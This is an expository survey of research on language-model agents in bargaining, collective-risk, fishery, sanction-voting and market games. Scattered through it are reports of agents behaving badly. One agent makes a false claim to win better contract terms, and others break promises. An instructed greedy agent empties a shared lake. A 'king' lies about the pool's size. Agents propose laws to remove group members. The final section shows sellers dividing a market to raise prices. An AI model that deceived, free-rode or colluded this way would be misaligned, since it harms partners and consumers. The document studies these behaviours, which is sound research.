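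Contracts that share points don't specify who helps whom or when, and unequal bargaining power is clearest in these contracts. On boards where only Blue needed help, 39% of the contracts gave points to one player and nothing to the other. When Red made a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it gained an average of 7.4 points from the contract. Red, the stronger player, also benefited from information. When two copies of GPT-4.1 could see each other's positions and chips, Red's contracts gave it a net 12.9 points on average, compared with 5.1 when they could not. Red also opened every negotiation, and it got about 60% of the points even on boards where the players were equally strong.

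Whether such a contract is unfair depends on what each player would have scored without it. In one game, Blue needed a single red chip. Red asked for 20 points in return, Blue offered 5, and they settled on 18, with Red paying no points. Although this looks exploitative, Blue gains more than Red if both players can finish in six moves. Blue uses its own chips for five moves and keeps 11, so it scores 75 and has 57 left after paying Red. Red gives up one chip and ends up with 65 + 18 = 83. Without the contract, Blue would have scored 0 and Red 70, so the contract is worth 57 points to Blue and 13 to Red.

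Gauthier's bargainers would split this gain of 70 points equally. That would require Blue to pay Red 40 points, but the game's rules limit the payment to 20, so the agents could not have agreed to this split. Owners who did not know which side their agent would play might instead prefer equal scores. Blue's offer of 5 points would have given each player 70, but Red can earn 70 alone, so Red would have gained nothing by helping.

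Bargaining power can also rest on a false belief. In the negotiation over squares described above, Blue claimed it could reach the goal alone by a longer route. The board made this impossible, and both players had seen Blue's best route and the chips it required. Red accepted the claim anyway and offered an extra green chip. A program that executes the contract would not correct this, nor would a judge that reads it, because the false claim affected the terms of the contract rather than how the players carried them out.

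### Whether the agents bound themselves

In these experiments, the software that runs the game also enforces the contracts. Christoffersen and colleagues point out that their agents can't break a contract, because signing it changes the rewards. An agent can still defect, but it can't then avoid the penalty. The same is true in *CoopEval*.

There is a good case that the agents still bound themselves. They wrote the terms, chose between them and were free to refuse. The game's operator had no stake in what they agreed, unlike Hobbes's sovereign, who makes the rules. People who sign a lease also rely on courts they did not set up, but the lease is still their own commitment.

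But the operator decided much more than a court usually does. It limited contracts to one payment per action, capped each player's promises at 20 points, and required everyone to sign. It also ruled out changes, so two players in CT-Bench who both regretted their contract had to carry it out, whereas two people who have made a joint commitment can release each other if they both want to. The agents therefore had a limited form of collective autonomy, in which they could choose their commitments but not revise them.

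We also learn little from the contracts about whether the agents were normatively bound. Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to classify the reasons that models gave for their choices. The models most often cited maximising their own points and playing an equilibrium strategy, and almost never cited conformity to social norms. This is unsurprising, since they had been told to maximise their points, but it means that the penalties are enough to explain why they cooperated.

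Unenforced promises are a better test. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept 99% of its promises to a copy of itself despite instructions to be selfish. This might have been prudence, since a player that still needs help has good reason to keep its partner happy. That reason is weaker for a player that controls the squares next to the goal, because it may no longer need its partner by the time it has to keep its promise. Across the models, players in this position broke 30% of their promises without a contract and 21% with shared points.

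The models therefore kept most of their promises when they had the least to gain from doing so. Having promised may have influenced their choices, or they may have failed to notice that they could profit by breaking their promises. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could check whether a model recognises the chance to profit in its reasoning and keeps its promise anyway, and whether its partner treats a broken promise as a wrong or merely as a reason to stop trading.

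The players also had no way to appeal the enforcement itself. When the judge approved a move that the contract did not cover, the other player lost a chip it did not owe, and the operator did not have to return it.

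## Six agents facing a shared disaster of uncertain likelihood

Agents that sign a contract to trade chips know what each chip is worth, but the value of avoiding a shared harm is harder to judge when the harm might never happen. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced a game about this problem.

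Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and then everyone sees what each player gave. If the pool holds at least 120 units at the end, the players keep whatever they have left. If it holds less, then with probability p a disaster strikes and they all lose their savings. Nobody gets a contribution back in either case.

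### When the target is worth reaching

An equal split of the target is 20 units each, or 2 per round. If every player pays this share, each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays anything, each keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, which averages 40(1 − p). Reaching the target is therefore better when 20 > 40(1 − p), or when p is above one half. Contributing nothing yields an average of only 4 at a risk of 0.9, but 28 at a risk of 0.3.

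Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, work out which outcomes are Nash equilibria when the probability of disaster, p, is less than 1. It is always an equilibrium for nobody to contribute, because one player can add at most 40 units and cannot reach the 120-unit threshold alone. There can also be an equilibrium in which the players contribute exactly 120 units. If they contributed more, someone could pay less and the group would still be safe. At exactly 120, a player who refuses to pay its part causes the group to fail and keeps 40(1 − p) units on average, so it prefers to pay as long as its part is no more than 40p. Six such payments can add up to 120 only if p is at least one half.

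Above that level, a player whose five companions pay 20 each does best to pay 20 too, much as each of Hume's rowers does best to row. On the bicycle, by contrast, a rider gains by coasting whatever the others do. But the players can still disagree about who pays. At a risk of 0.9, another equilibrium has one player paying nothing and the other five paying 24 each. Those five keep 16 each, more than the 4 each could expect to keep by paying nothing, while the sixth keeps all 40.

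### Five language models play the game

Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five models, each from a different company. They chose models that someone might plausibly use to run many agents at once, rather than the most capable ones. In every round, each agent received the rules and a record of what every player had given so far. The agents could not talk to each other, and each decision was a separate call to the model with no memory of earlier calls.

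In the first set of games, all six players were copies of one model. Each model played ten games at each of 11 risk levels, from 0 to 1. The table also includes a later test in which the prompt told each agent that only its own payoff mattered.

| Model | Units paid at no risk | Units paid at risks of 0.1 and 0.9 | Units paid at no risk, told only own payoff matters | Games that reached the target | Average payoff |
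|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 100% | 5.0 |

The last two columns cover all 11 risk levels. Players who always made the best joint choice would average 25.5. (GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate includes the ten games without risk, in which it sensibly paid nothing.)

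People respond to the size of the risk. In the experiment by Milinski and colleagues, half of the groups reached the target when the risk of disaster was 0.9, and none did when it was 0.1. Every model except Grok contributed almost the same amount at every positive risk. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna contributed even when there was no risk, although this left the contributor with less and protected nobody.

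The models lost points in different ways. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna lost points mostly at low risk, by paying toward a target that was not worth reaching. Grok's agents kept paying after the pool was full. Qwen's agents usually paid 2 units a round until the last round, when almost all of them paid nothing, which left the pool at around 108.

The prompt could have caused some of this, since it stated that the group "must" reach the target and hinted twice at an equal split. Removing the hints did not lower any model's contributions. Telling the agents that only their own payoff mattered had more effect, but Claude and Gemini still contributed about 20 units at a risk of 0.1. With that instruction, only GPT-5.6 Luna clearly adjusted its contributions to the risk, from 7.7 units at 0.1 to 20.1 at 0.9.

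When Huynh and colleagues asked Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna in separate calls which choice had the higher average payoff, the models usually answered correctly. Their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions hardly did. A very cautious player might reasonably pay 20 at a risk of 0.1, because reaching the target removes any chance of ending with nothing, but caution cannot explain paying when the risk is zero.

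### How one missing payment undoes a group

Huynh and colleagues also placed one model beside five scripted partners, without telling it they were scripted. In some games the partners never paid, so the target was out of reach. In others they paid 4 units every round and reached the target without the model's help. The best choice in both cases was to pay nothing, but no model did so in any game. The models played 186 of the 1,000 games with scripted partners perfectly, and in all 186 the best choice was the equal split.

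An agent that doesn't know its partners might reasonably pay at first to see how they respond, but it has no such reason once further payments cannot change the outcome. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna paid little or nothing after that point, while Qwen and Grok wasted 8 to 16 more units per game. Arithmetic errors may explain some of this waste, because the prompt did not show the pool's running total.

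When its five partners each paid 2 units every round, Qwen paid 2 for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so the pool ended at 118, just short of the target, in almost every game. At a risk of 0.9, skipping the last payment saves an agent 2 units but lowers its average payoff from 20 to 2.2, and its partners average 2.0.

The same thing happened in groups that mixed two models. Groups of six Gemini agents never missed the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. When the pool entered the last round short by one equal share from each agent, Qwen contributed nothing 92% of the time, compared with 0.1% for Gemini. Groups of Claude agents could still reach the target with a Qwen agent because Claude agents tended to contribute slightly more than necessary. To be safe, a group should therefore aim somewhat above its target, although generosity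 also encourages free-riding. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, contributed only 10.5 units when grouped with five Grok agents.

Huynh and colleagues then used the payoffs to model a population in which agents copy models that earn more. If the population is a single group of six, selection favours Qwen most. As the payoffs of 2.2 and 2.0 illustrate, a model that contributes less than its companions earns more than they do, even if it has caused the group to fail. At a risk of 0.9, groups selected this way would reach the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if the models were chosen at random.

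In a population of 30 that forms groups at random, selection favours Gemini at risks of 0.5 and 0.9, and Qwen only at 0.1. This is partly because an agent that makes its own group fail now also competes with agents in groups that succeeded. The result depends on which models are available and how strongly agents favour higher earners. Still, it suggests that an owner who compares an agent only with its teammates could pick the one that makes the team fail.

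### Why steady contributions are not a commitment

The Gemini agents had no joint commitment in Gilbert's sense, even though nearly all of them contributed exactly 2 units in every round. They couldn't exchange messages, so none had expressed the readiness that Gilbert requires of each party. If one had stopped contributing, the others could not have accused it of breaking a promise.

The payments are also weak evidence of a private resolution. Someone who resolves to save for a house can remember that decision when tempted to spend the money. A Gemini agent had only the record of past moves, and it may have just continued the pattern. It also paid when there was no disaster to prevent, which suggests that its payments did not depend on the purpose a commitment would have served. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the agents may have settled on an equal split because it is an obvious choice,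 or that training may have encouraged models to pay their share, but they tested neither explanation.

A better test would let only some groups exchange pledges, and then make it profitable to break a pledge. If the pledge matters, agents that made one should pay more than those that didn't, and they should stop if the whole group agrees to release them. Without this comparison, games between copies of one model cannot show whether the pledge matters, because six agents that always pay 2 look the same as six that are keeping a promise to pay 2.

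A reliable habit is still useful to an agent's partners because they can plan around it, but they cannot renegotiate it if the risk turns out to be lower than they thought.

### Pledging before the risk is known

Suppose six agents can make a binding pledge, perhaps with a contract like those in the previous section. They know the risk is either 0.9 or 0.3, and q is the chance that it is 0.9. They can make no pledge, pledge firmly to pay 20 each, or make a pledge that lapses if they learn before paying that the risk is 0.3.

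| Arrangement | Payoff if the risk is 0.9 | Payoff if the risk is 0.3 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge, and nobody pays | 4 | 28 | 28 − 24q |
| Firm pledge | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Pledge that can lapse | 20 | 28 | 28 − 8q |

The firm pledge is better than no pledge when 20 > 28 − 24q, so q must be above one third. When q is one third, the average risk is (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3)/3 = 0.5, the same threshold as before. Agents that care only about their average payoff can therefore treat an uncertain risk as a known risk equal to the average.

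A clause that allows revision raises the expected payoff by 8(1 − q) over a firm pledge. If both risks are equally likely, the agents average 16 with no pledge, 20 with a firm pledge and 24 with a revisable one, which can lapse. The clause can also make joining worthwhile for sceptics. An agent that puts q at 0.2 expects 23.2 if nobody contributes, so it would refuse a firm pledge worth 20 but accept a revisable one worth 26.4.

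The clause loses value if the news comes late. After five rounds at 2 units a round, each agent has 30 left. If the agents then learn that the risk is 0.3, stopping gives each an expected 30 × 0.7 = 21, only 1 more than the 20 they would keep by finishing. After six rounds, stopping gives 28 × 0.7 = 19.6, so they should finish, even though they would have been wrong to start had they known the risk. Waiting five rounds and then contributing 4 units a round would keep the full value of the clause, but a single missed contribution would then leave the group short of its target.

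### What a right to revise costs

A member might use the clause dishonestly. Suppose any agent may withdraw if it concludes that the risk is 0.3, but the risk is really 0.9. One agent says it considers the risk low and leaves. The other five would rather pay 24 each than face the disaster, so the agent that left keeps 40 instead of 20. Every member has the same incentive to lie, and the others cannot easily prove that a member is lying about its estimate. If three leave, the remaining three can reach the target only by giving up everything they have.

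Honest mistakes also cause losses. Suppose nobody lies and one withdrawal releases everyone, but each agent has an independent 5% chance of mistaking a risk of 0.9 for 0.3. The chance that at least one of the six makes this mistake is about 26%, in which case every agent loses 16 units. If q is 0.8, the clause gains 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 units on average from the cases where the risk is low, but loses about 0.8 × 0.26 × 16 = 3.3 units from mistakes, so the firm pledge is better. If q is 0.5, the clause gains 4 units and loses about 2.1, so it is worth having. Letting one member end the pledge therefore becomes less worthwhile as the serious risk becomes more likely.

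The group can reduce both problems by adopting the rule that no member can cancel a collective commitment alone, so that revising it requires a joint decision. If that decision must be unanimous, one liar cannot leave and one mistaken agent cannot release the rest, but one mistaken agent can keep everyone contributing when the risk is low. A vote of four out of six would avoid most mistakes in both directions if the agents' errors were independent, but six copies of one model that read the same evidence would probably make the same mistake. The pledge could instead depend on a published forecast, but whoever produced the forecast would then have power over the commitment.

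### When people do not know the target

So far the agents have known how much they need to contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, compared uncertainty about the size of the loss with uncertainty about the target for avoiding it. Their 400 participants played in groups of ten. Each could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. In the basic version, everyone lost €15 unless the group bought 150 chips. In other versions, the loss was a random amount between €10 and €20, the target was a random number between 100 and 200, or both were random. The players announced non-binding pledges before buying chips.

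| What the players did not know | Average pledge per player | Average purchase per player | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.7 | 15.1 | 8 of 10 |
| The size of the loss | 14.4 | 15.6 | 10 of 10 |
| The target | 15.8 | 7.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 15.5 | 8.0 | 0 of 10 |

When the players knew the target, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When only the target was uncertain, 82% bought fewer than they had pledged, and when the loss was uncertain too, 75% did.

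No outside party enforced the pledges in any version, so the difference came from the players' incentives. With a known target of 150, a player can lose €15 by buying one chip too few. If the target could be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, and every chip also pays €0.05, so a €1 chip returns €0.20. The same chip is worth €2 to the group, so uncertainty about the target creates a social dilemma.

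By this arithmetic, an extra €1 chip is worth contributing only if the range of possible targets is narrower than about 16 chips. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted such a dividing line and found that behaviour changed sharply around it. In their later experiment, 40% of groups avoided disaster when the range was 10 chips wide, and none did when it was 20 or more.

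Uncertainty about the damage did not reduce cooperation in the 2012 experiment because even a loss of €10 was large enough to justify the effort. In the example with risks of 0.9 and 0.3, the agents would want to act differently at each risk, so they might want a clause that lets them revise their commitment.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested what happens when people learn more about the target partway through. Groups of six played ten rounds with $40 each, and anyone in a group that missed the target lost 90% of their remaining money. At first they knew only that the target was between $0 and $240. They made non-binding pledges in rounds 1 and 6. Just before the second pledges, some groups unexpectedly learned that the target was between $108 and $132, and others that it was between $84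 and $156.

Groups with the precise news contributed $124 on average, compared with $109 for those with the vaguer news and $101 for those with none. Their average chance of avoiding disaster was 61%, compared with 42% for groups with no news, but this difference was not statistically significant with only ten groups in each condition. Pledges changed little between the two rounds, so a second chance to pledge seems to have mattered less than the quality of the information. Even with the precise news, only 20% of groups reached the $132 that guaranteed safety, or $22 per member.

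### Handing the decision to a delegate

People can also bind themselves more firmly to a plan by letting a program carry it out. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) used the six-player game with a target of 120 and a risk of 0.9. Some participants played for themselves. Others either chose one of five simple agents or set an agent's rules themselves. The agent then played all ten rounds for them, and they could not change it once the game began.

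Eight of 12 groups of people reached the target, as did 13 of 15 groups of chosen agents and 7 of 8 groups of customised agents. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegation can be a commitment device, because it stops people from abandoning a plan or retaliating when others seem to shirk. But with so few groups, chance could easily explain the differences. Each owner also chose separately, so each group of agents had six individual commitments rather than one joint commitment.

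A delegate can follow a fixed rule and still respond to what others do. One of the five agents contributed only when the other players had together contributed 10 units or less in the previous round, and its owner could not change this rule during the game. Such a rule is safer than a general right to withdraw because it specifies in advance what will change the agent's behaviour, but it cannot deal with events that its owner did not foresee. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues conclude in *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma* (2024) that even the wrong delegate is better than making mistakes directly.

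Most participants would nevertheless rather play for themselves next time, Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021) report in *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, the preprint of the 2022 study. Those who had customised their agents were more willing to delegate again.

In another version, three people played alongside three agents taken from successful customised groups, and 11 of 16 groups reached the target. The participants did not know which players were agents. Among those whose groups failed, 80% believed the people had contributed more, although the agents had contributed slightly more. A mixed group that misses its target may therefore blame the wrong members.

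## Simulated fisheries run by language-model agents

The fish that a group leaves in the water breed next month's catch, so people who share a fishery have to restrain themselves again every month. Most simulations of this problem with language models descend from GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five copies of one model play fishermen on a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month has four steps:

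1. Each agent privately decides how many tons to catch.
2. The catches happen at the same time, and everyone then sees who took how much.
3. The agents discuss whatever they like in ordinary language.
4. The remaining fish double in number, up to 100 tons.

The fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons. Otherwise the run ends after 12 months. Each agent's reward is the total amount it catches.

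Starting from a full lake, the five agents can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, or 10 each. If they take 12 each, 40 tons remain and grow to 80. Another month at 12 leaves 20 tons, which grow to 40, and in the third month there aren't enough fish for each agent to take 12.

A single agent can still gain by taking too much. Suppose one takes 20 tons while the others take 10 each. The lake refills only to 80 tons, and the group must cut its catch from 50 tons to 30 the next month to restore it. If they share this cut equally, each gives up 4 tons, so the offender is still 6 tons ahead. GovSim has no fines, and the others can only complain.

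### From 2024 to newer models

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake scenario and on two mathematically identical scenarios, one about sheep on a pasture and one about factories on a river. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for 12 months in 53.3% of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7%, and most models never did.

Many of these failures came from poor foresight. When a model had to choose a catch by itself, it picked a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time. Agents survived four months longer on average when their memory included a one-sentence warning that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than the sustainable amount. Discussion also helped, and without it the four best models overused the resource by 22%.

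Newer models seem to do better, although nobody has run them under quite the same conditions. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, used eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. On an ordinary lake, 72.5% of runs lasted 12 rounds. But Rehm's agents also need 7 tons a round to live, and only 52.5% of runs lasted that long without anyone starving.

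*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) describes a simpler game with no discussion, in which GPT-5 and o3 preserved the resource in all five of their runs. GPT-4o and the small GPT-4o-mini did too, which suggests that this game is easier than GovSim, so a high score in it is weak evidence of progress.

### One greedy outsider

Piatti and colleagues also let four GPT-4o agents fish together for three months, then added a fifth instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. In some runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

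Others have found talk less effective. *Restitution Over Deterrence*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that one greedy outsider emptied the lake within two to three rounds despite social pressure. Two Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained the outsider through conversation, but a formal rule worked much better. If a majority voted to sanction an agent, its catch went straight back into the lake, which improved results by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four families of models. Expelling the outsider or returning its catch later was less effective.

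GovSim's arithmetic suggests why. Suppose four agents take 10 tons each from a full lake and an outsider takes 45.

| Response | Fish left before regrowth | Stock next month |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or expulsion | 15 | 30 |
| Catch returned after regrowth | 15 | 75 |
| Catch returned at once | 60 | 100 |

Expulsion prevents further theft but does not replace the fish already taken. The four remaining agents would have to stop fishing for two months to refill the lake. If the outsider had taken 56 tons, only 4 tons would remain, and the fishery would collapse before expulsion could help. Immediate restitution also works on an agent that no penalty can deter, because it undoes the damage whether or not the offender learns anything. Expulsion might compare better over a longer period, since restitution requires a new vote after each offence.

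This remedy works only if the harm can be reversed. Software can put simulated fish back alive, and a platform could return money or unused computing time, but it could not undo the leak of a secret. A majority could also confiscate the catch of a member who had done nothing wrong.

The experiment used eight seeds, the numbers that set the random choices in a run. If each seed produced one run with restitution and one without, and restitution made no difference, all eight pairs would differ in the same direction only 0.8% of the time (2 in 256). Eight seeds are therefore enough to show that a large and consistent effect is real, and the reported p-value is below 0.015. They are much weaker evidence of how reliable the rule is, because a rule that fails in 30% of runs would still succeed in all eight about 6% of the time. More seeds would not show what happens when two outsiders cooperate,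 or when the outsider takes just little enough to avoid a vote.

### Who pays to punish

A voter can support restitution without giving anything up, and doing so gives every voter more fish to catch later. Punishment is harder to sustain when the punisher has to give something up. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models would punish under that condition, using a public goods game instead of a fishery.

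Seven agents play 15 rounds. In each round they choose between a group that allows sanctions and one that doesn't, then decide how many of their 20 tokens to contribute to their group's project. The game multiplies the contributions by 1.6 and divides the total equally within the group. The experimenters give members of the sanctioning group another 20 tokens to spend on sanctions, and members keep whatever they don't spend. Each token spent either gives another member 1 token as a reward or takes 3 away as a punishment.

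If all seven agents join the sanctioning group and one contributes nothing, that agent keeps 20 tokens but loses 20 × 1.6/7 = 4.6 from its share of the project, so it gains 15.4 overall. Six punishment tokens would cancel this gain. If the offender then contributed in full, each of the other six would gain 4.6 tokens a round, so one agent that paid for all the punishment would recover its 6 tokens in two rounds. But, as in Ostrom's laboratory, the other five would gain just as much without paying.

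The table compares some of the models with the people in the earlier experiment on which the game is based.

| Players | Share of choices for the sanctioning group | Average contribution | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93% (final rounds) | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59% | 14.9 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 |
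| o1-mini | 28% | 5.4 | 0.60 |

Most of the ordinary models joined the sanctioning group almost every time, but they used it to reward one another. A reward moves a token from one member to another, so the group as a whole loses nothing, whereas a punishment destroys four tokens. It is unclear what would happen if a determined free-rider joined, since an agent that only gives rewards can't take away what a free-rider has gained.

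Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that models trained to reason at length were worse at cooperating. For example, o1-mini's output included the argument that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff. Later results are mixed, and in Rehm's harshest fishery, extended reasoning raised the share of runs in which nobody starved from 2.5% to 27.5%.

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, built a simulated fishery where an agent loses some of its wealth whenever it punishes another, and starves if its wealth falls below zero. In a version with simple rule-following agents, cooperation declined faster when they turned punishment off. They did not repeat this test with language models, so their results do not show whether the models' punishments had any effect.

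### Norms and laws put to a vote

Gupta and colleagues did test voting with language models. Each agent proposes a norm in a sentence or two, and all the agents vote on the proposals. Every agent then sees the winning norm before it next decides how hard to fish and whom to punish. The agents don't have the formula that links their effort to their payoff, but they can see how well others have done and imitate them.

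Groups that could vote but not imitate lasted an average of 27.1 rounds out of a possible 50. Groups that could imitate but not vote lasted 17.6, and groups that could do neither lasted 16.2. Voting without imitation worked especially well for agents that began with a selfish outlook, which lasted 38.2 rounds. Imitation may have hurt them because the agent with the most fish in a given month is often the one that has taken too many. GPT-4o was an exception, as it lasted only 16.7 rounds with voting alone and did better when it could also imitate.

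This kind of norm depends on agents following it and judging one another. Rehm instead let agents write laws as Python code. A law can limit catches, impose penalties, move resources between members and a common treasury, or remove a member. A program tests each proposal on a copy of the fishery, the agents see a summary of its effects, and it becomes law if a majority votes for it. The law then runs automatically every round, so no agent has to spend its own resources enforcing it.

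The five agents need 35 tons a round between them. Rehm compared an ordinary lake with two that gradually shrink.

| Lake | Sustainable catch at the end | Nobody starves, no laws | Nobody starves, with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 tons | 52.5% | 75% |
| Shrinking | 32.5 tons | 5% | 5% |
| Shrinking further | 28 tons | 0% | 2.5% |

The gain on the ordinary lake is promising, but it is no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. On the worst lake, the final catch is exactly enough for four agents, so the group must remove someone, draw on savings or let someone starve. (Rehm counts a run as a success if the only members lost were removed by law.)

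The agents often proposed removing members. Across all three lakes, 16.9% of proposals were laws whose preview named the agent to be removed, but only 1.6% of these passed. Many of these proposals were harsher than a healthy lake would require. Of 118 such proposals on the worst lake, 91 would have removed at least two members.

Rehm then took one law from these runs and varied when the removal would happen. The law received 8% of votes when the removal was immediate and the preview named the victim, and 55% when the removal would come later and the preview did not mention it. Two-thirds of those voting on the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so most of them had noticed it. Letting voters read the law's full code did not close the gap.

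Giving groups money worked better than exiling members. Rehm gave some groups on the worst lake a treasury of 100 units, enough to cover a shortfall of 7 units a round for 14 rounds, but the agents still had to pass laws to distribute it. Nobody starved in 11 of 40 runs, and in ten of those all five members remained.

### When one agent has more power

Every agent has the same rights in all these fisheries, but Borah's simulation, SovSim, varies those rights. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120, and whatever they leave doubles each round, up to $120. In the equal version, each can take up to $30 a round. In the "boss" version, one agent moves last, after seeing what the others took. In the "king" version, the last agent can also take everything that remains. In the final version, the king announces the size of the pool before the others choose, and may lie about it. The agents can't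 talk to or punish one another.

| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The survival rate is the share of runs in which the pool lasted 12 rounds, with five runs per cell. Across all eleven models, it fell by 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king who could lie.

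GPT-5's results show how much a limit on the strongest member can matter. A boss can take the full $30 without ruining the pool if the three workers take $9 each, because the remaining $63 grows back to $120. Workers can't make up for a king who takes everything, even if they know the truth about the pool. In a separate test, o4-mini detected every false announcement about the pool, yet its own groups with a lying king lasted 1.2 rounds on average.

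A king of this kind has power over the resource but no duty to protect anyone, whereas Hobbes's sovereign exists to protect its subjects. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explored Hobbes's theory in *Artificial Leviathan*, an early simulation with agents whose main goal is survival. Each day the agents choose whether to farm, trade or fight over food and land. They can also choose to submit to a sovereign, but the designers built the violent world that makes submission attractive.

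Rehm tested giving one agent, the ruler, the power to enact laws without a vote. On the worst lake, the success rate rose from 2.5% to 15%, a difference that chance could explain. The ruler enacted every removal it proposed, but it passed slightly fewer laws overall than groups did by majority vote.

### What the agents decided for themselves

The studies differ a great deal in how much of the institution the agents made.

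| Study | What the agents chose | What the experimenters supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues | Their catches and any informal limits | Public catch records and a monthly discussion |
| *Restitution Over Deterrence* | Whether to sanction a member | The penalty, the voting rule and the outsider |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Which group to join, and whom to reward or punish | Both groups, the price of sanctions and tokens to pay for them |
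| Gupta and colleagues | The wording of the norm, and whom to punish | The vote, the cost of punishment and each agent's initial outlook |
| Rehm | The laws, including penalties and removals | Majority rule and the list of things a law could change |
| Borah | How much to take, and what the king announced | The ranks, the order of moves and the limits on taking |
| Dai and colleagues | Whether to farm, trade, fight or submit | Scarce resources and the aim of survival |

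Rehm's agents come closest to collective normative autonomy, because they wrote rules that bound them all and could pass new ones. They could not change the majority-voting rule, and their willingness to be bound depended heavily on the prompt. In a test vote under severe scarcity, agents accepted their own removal 91% of the time when prompted with a sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5% of the time when prompted with one about self-interest. Whoever writes the prompt could therefore decide the outcome of the vote.

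Huang, Truong and colleagues argue in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* that people should have a say in the values built into such institutions for as long as people bear the consequences. Under this view, agents could still write their own catch limits, but people outside the group would have a say in some of its rules.

### Whether the models are repeating what they have read

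Language models have probably been trained on many accounts of Ostrom's work and the tragedy of the commons. An agent that proposes a catch limit, monitoring and fines may therefore be solving its problem or repeating a familiar answer. Gupta and colleagues were similarly concerned that games with openly stated payoffs may prompt models to retrieve behaviour from their training, so they hid the payoffs. But a shared lake with voting and punishment is still easy to recognise.

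Some evidence suggests that the models were not simply reciting their training data. The 2024 models' training data presumably covered overfishing too, yet they needed a reminder of what would happen if everyone overfished. The models that rewarded one another in the sanctioning group also differed from the human results, in which punishment was more common. On the other hand, o1-mini's case for contributing nothing is the standard textbook argument. Models in GovSim also did better with fish than with sheep or factories, although the mathematics was identical. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is simpler to reason about because it has only one quantity to track, but it may also be more familiar.

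A rule that agents repeat from their training text can protect a lake as well as one they work out themselves, so the difference matters little if the only goal is to keep the fish alive. It matters more for the claim that the agents govern themselves for their own reasons, and for predicting what they will do in situations their training text doesn't describe. Researchers could test for the difference with a resource that breaks the usual pattern, such as a weed that chokes the lake unless the group removes at least 60 tons a month. Agents that understood their situation would agree to harvest more, while agents repeating the usual lesson about shared resources would urge one another to hold back.

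## Simulated sellers that divide a market among themselves

Fishers who limit their catches leave more fish for one another. Sellers who limit their output also protect something they share, a high price, which benefits every seller whether or not it held back, but customers have to pay that price. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) defines collusion as cooperation at the expense of competitors, consumers or society. A group of colluding sellers does more harm to everyone else when it is better at keeping its own members in line.

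### How two sellers gain and buyers lose

In Cournot competition, each seller chooses how much to produce, and the price depends on the total. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had language models act as two sellers in a version with two products, A and B. If the sellers together produce Q units of a product, each unit sells for 100 − Q/2. In the main setting, Seller 1 makes A for 40 a unit and B for 50, and Seller 2 makes A for 50 and B for 40.

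If the sellers compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and neither can gain by changing its own quantities. If they divide the market, each makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other.

| | Sellers compete | Sellers divide the market |
|---|---|---|
| Units sold of each product | 73.3 | 60 |
| Price | 63.3 | 70 |
| Profit of each seller | 1,444 | 1,800 |
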